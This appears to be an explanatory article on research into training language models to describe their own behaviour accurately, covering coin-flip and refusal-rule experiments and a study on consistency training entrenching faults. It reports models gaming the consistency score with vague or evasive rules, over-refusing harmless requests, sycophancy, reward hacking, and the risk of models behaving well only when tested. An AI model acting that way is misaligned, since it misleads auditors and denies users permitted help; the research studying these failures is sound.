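When a description and a response score well together, training makes both more likely. The training update for the description now depends on the response, which never happens under SFT when the two are in separate training examples.

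Pres and colleagues can also use only one part of this update. In what they call explanation training, they hold one response fixed, sample several descriptions, and raise the probability of the descriptions that predict the response better than the others do. In behaviour training, they hold a description fixed and compare several responses. Mixed training gives both parts equal weight. The researchers therefore choose whether the descriptions, the responses, or both should change, because the penalty alone does not specify this.

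By default, the fixed response is the model's most probable one. If the model criticises a poem 55% of the time, that response is always criticism, and a description such as "I always criticise" receives the maximum score. Pres and colleagues note that averaging the score over many sampled pairs would capture the whole distribution better.

Self-CTRL is one of several attempts to train models directly to explain themselves accurately. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* proposes another, which turns existing measures of faithfulness into a reward for reinforcement learning.

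### A hundred biased coins

For their first test, Pres and colleagues chose a behaviour they could measure exactly. They invented 100 named coins, each with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce strings of flips for each. For 50 coins, the fine-tuning data also included a short program stating the coin's bias, and for the other 50 it contained only flips. They then ran explanation training on 40 of the flips-only coins and held back the remaining ten.

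The consistency function is the average log-probability of the model's flips according to its stated bias:

φ = share of heads × log(stated bias) + share of tails × log(1 − stated bias)

If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −0.611, 0.5 scores −0.693 and 0.9 scores −0.765. The score is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. It works as a consistency term here, unlike the SFT loss, because the target comes from the model's own flips instead of a dataset.

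The researchers used a version of R² to measure how well the model's stated biases matched its flips. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the model did no better than stating the average bias for every coin, and a negative value means it did worse. After SFT alone, R² for the 40 coins was −0.23. The model had learned to flip these coins and had learned from other coins how to state a bias, but it couldn't combine the two. Explanation training raised R² to 0.65, even though the researchers never told the model the true biases of these coins.

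With Self-CTRL, R² on the ten held-out coins rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Another model, trained by SFT alone on flips and true biases for all 90 of the other coins, scored 0.62 on the same ten. With only ten coins and one random seed, that difference is too small to mean anything. Before explanation training, the model had seen only flips for both the 40 coins and the ten, yet its scores on the two groups differed by almost 0.5. When the researchers compared stated biases with the true ones instead of the model's flips, SFT on 90 coins scored higher, at 0.69 versus 0.63 for Self-CTRL.

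The near-tie is evidence against the claim that consistency requires a consistency term. The 40 extra descriptions in the SFT data raised R² from 0.24 to 0.62 on coins that had no descriptions, even though the loss still scored flips and descriptions separately. In effect, enough matched data substituted for the term. Guo and colleagues had also found coupling without such a term, but only under some training conditions.

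Self-CTRL's advantage was that it did not need those 40 descriptions. That is a small advantage for coins, because the researchers had chosen the biases and could have written them down. For flattery, a developer would first have to measure how often the model flatters. SFT on the measured rate can then change the behaviour itself, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. Self-CTRL addresses this by sampling new flips throughout training, and in the coin task it also penalises drift from the flips the model produced at the start.

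Pres and colleagues don't report a comparison with SFT on the model's own measured flip rates for the same 40 coins. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on comparing flips and descriptions at every step and how much would come from any accurate information about those coins.

### Rules about refusing

Most behaviour is harder to score than coin flips. For their second test, Pres and colleagues asked the same Llama model to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving privacy or stereotypes. The model had to specify what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They trained on 756 requests from eight categories.

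No formula can check whether a response follows a rule written in English, so the researchers used eight copies of the original Llama as a jury. They told four to favour a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and four to oppose one. φ was the average verdict. The eight verdicts should agree more closely when the rule is precise.

| | Original model | Explanation training | Behaviour training | Mixed training |
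|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that its rule implied it would refuse | 36% | 92% | 62% | 91% |
| Complied with harmful requests on HarmBench | 15% | – | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of possible improvement in predictions from reading the rule | −0.09 | 0.81 | −0.29 | 0.66 |

For the first row, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept according to that rule. Explanation training raised the share of predicted refusals that came true from 36% to 92%, and almost all the predicted acceptances still came true. The second row uses HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Explanation training also reduced harmful compliance, but by less than behaviour training did. The model with the most predictive rules (first row) was not the one that became safest (second row).

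The 92% may partly reflect easier requests. Gemini wrote each model's requests from that model's own rule, and a rule that bans only instructions for suicide or making explosives leads to requests that most assistants would refuse. The third row avoids this problem by using the same 400 borderline requests for every model. Gemini predicted the original model's responses with 73% accuracy without seeing a rule and about 71% after reading the model's rule. After explanation training, reading the rule raised accuracy from 73% to about 95%. Some of this gain may come from a simple correction, because if the model accepts nearly all borderline requests, a rule that bans only extreme harms is enough to predict its responses.

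Behaviour training had the opposite effect on this measure. Gemini predicted the behaviour-trained model with 78.5% accuracy without a rule, but only about 72% with one. Pres and colleagues attribute this largely to the rules being vague, since behaviour training leaves them mostly unchanged. Changing responses to satisfy a vague rule moves the model towards generic good behaviour, which an outsider can predict without seeing the rule.

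### What happens without the joint score

Pres and colleagues also trained two models with the same prompts and reinforcement learning procedure but without joint scoring. In one, the judge received a description and assessed whether it accurately described how the judge itself would respond. In the other, the judge received a response and assessed whether it would endorse giving that response. Because the judge was a copy of the original model, these controls could draw on any information the original model already contained about itself.

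Checking descriptions against the model's actual responses worked much better than asking the model whether the descriptions sounded like it. On validation requests, the jury's consistency score was 0.84 after explanation training and 0.42 for the control. This comparison is biased towards Self-CTRL because it trained on the jury's score, but it is still the paper's most direct evidence for the consistency term.

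The evidence is weaker for behaviour training. The jury scored it at 0.77 and its control at 0.61. However, when Gemini wrote new requests from each model's rules, the control did slightly better, even though its training had never compared a response with a rule. Pres and colleagues suggest that the judge already had a usable standard for how it should behave, and that scoring responses against one sampled rule may have narrowed it. Self-CTRL did combine safety and predictive rules better than either control. But an ordinary reward that scores each response by itself seems able to produce much of the improvement in how well behaviour matched the rules.

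### Agreement that helps nobody

A model can satisfy φ without becoming useful to an auditor. Pres and colleagues found that models often converged on a principle such as "be safe" for every category. Responses rarely break a rule that vague, so it scores well without helping an auditor predict what the model will do. They responded by making the categories more distinct, asking for specific conditions and using jurors with conflicting views.

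The researchers first wanted jurors to estimate how likely each response was under the stated rule, as in the coin task. A vague rule would then have scored badly, because it makes no response much more likely than another. But the jurors' estimates varied too little to train on, so the researchers instead asked them whether each response followed the rule. A permissive rule passes this test easily, which the researchers call the method's biggest limitation.

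In some examples, explanation training made the model's stated rule less informative without changing its behavior. A user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" with a university and to flag minority candidates who might struggle. The original model stated a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help. After explanation training, the model was still willing to help, but its rule now listed only suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the locations of public figures' homes. The score rose from 0 to 1 because the rule no longer contradicted the model's behavior, but an auditor would have to infer the model's attitude to discrimination from what the rule leaves out.

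The jurors had instructions to reject any rule that didn't address the request's topic, but all eight accepted a rule about credit card hacking, suicide methods and physical harm when the request was for a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's priorities. A high score therefore doesn't show that a description covers the behaviour an auditor asked about.

A model can also easily make its self-descriptions match its actions by refusing everything and saying that it does. During behaviour training, the researchers therefore added a reward for engaging with a request unless the stated rule called for a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary SFT on instructions. The consistency term thus had to be combined with a pointwise loss, and even then the behaviour-trained model refused 10% of 300 harmless user requests, up from between 1% and 3%.

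The effect of consistency training also depends on the requests used in it. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model complied with almost everything from the start. A vague rule and a precise one could both fit that behaviour, and training barely improved an outsider's predictions. In the flattery example, a model that saw only excellent poems during consistency training could describe itself as either a harsh critic or a flatterer, since both would praise them.

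Rare behaviour raises a similar difficulty. If a model flatters one user in fifty, a sample of eight responses will contain no flattery 85% of the time. A score based only on the most probable response may never reflect the flattery. Pres and colleagues accept that Self-CTRL may miss such cases, and they did not test it on deliberately adversarial requests.

In *Position*, Pres and colleagues also consider a longer-term risk. Strong pressure for consistency across many situations might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. But they argue that a model trained to describe itself accurately should be easier to oversee and might report its own deceptive aims. Neither the coin task nor the refusal task tests these possibilities.

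### When consistency preserves a fault

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* provides the broadest evidence that a model can agree with itself and still behave badly. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, producing 108 models. They then applied seven methods that make a model agree with itself. Some trained it on its most confident answer or on its own revision of a draft. Others trained it to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. None of the methods compared a self-description with behaviour, so the results bear on Self-CTRL only by analogy.

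| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Relying on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

The sycophantic models confirmed a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. Training them to match their internal activations with and without the cue increased this fault by 19 percentage points on average, while reducing reward hacking by 55 points. Earlier research had found that the same kind of training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier research started from ordinary models, whose answers without the cue were mostly sound. Their own models were already sycophantic, so those answers often contained the fault, which the training then copied.

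Africa and Mani also ran a control that trained each model on its single most likely answers, without selecting for consistency. This reduced reward hacking by 7 points and hardly affected sycophancy, whereas training on the model's revised drafts raised sycophancy by 8 points. They conclude that much of the improvement in the other faults came from training on the model's own text, and that selection and revision made sycophancy worse. The evidence for the second conclusion is modest, since they report a statistically significant difference from the control for only one method.

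The harm may also depend on earlier training. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in base models but hardly changed it in instruction-tuned versions. However, it also raised the average score on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models help with harmful requests, from 0.003 to 0.113 (higher is worse). The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

For self-descriptions, the risk depends on whether training changes the description or the behaviour. Training the description could teach a model that flatters poets in its reviews to report that it does so, which would help an auditor even though the reviews stayed the same. Training the behaviour makes the reviews fit the model's self-description. If a model's self-description is that it always encourages poets, it will learn to praise more weak poems, and its consistency score will go up.
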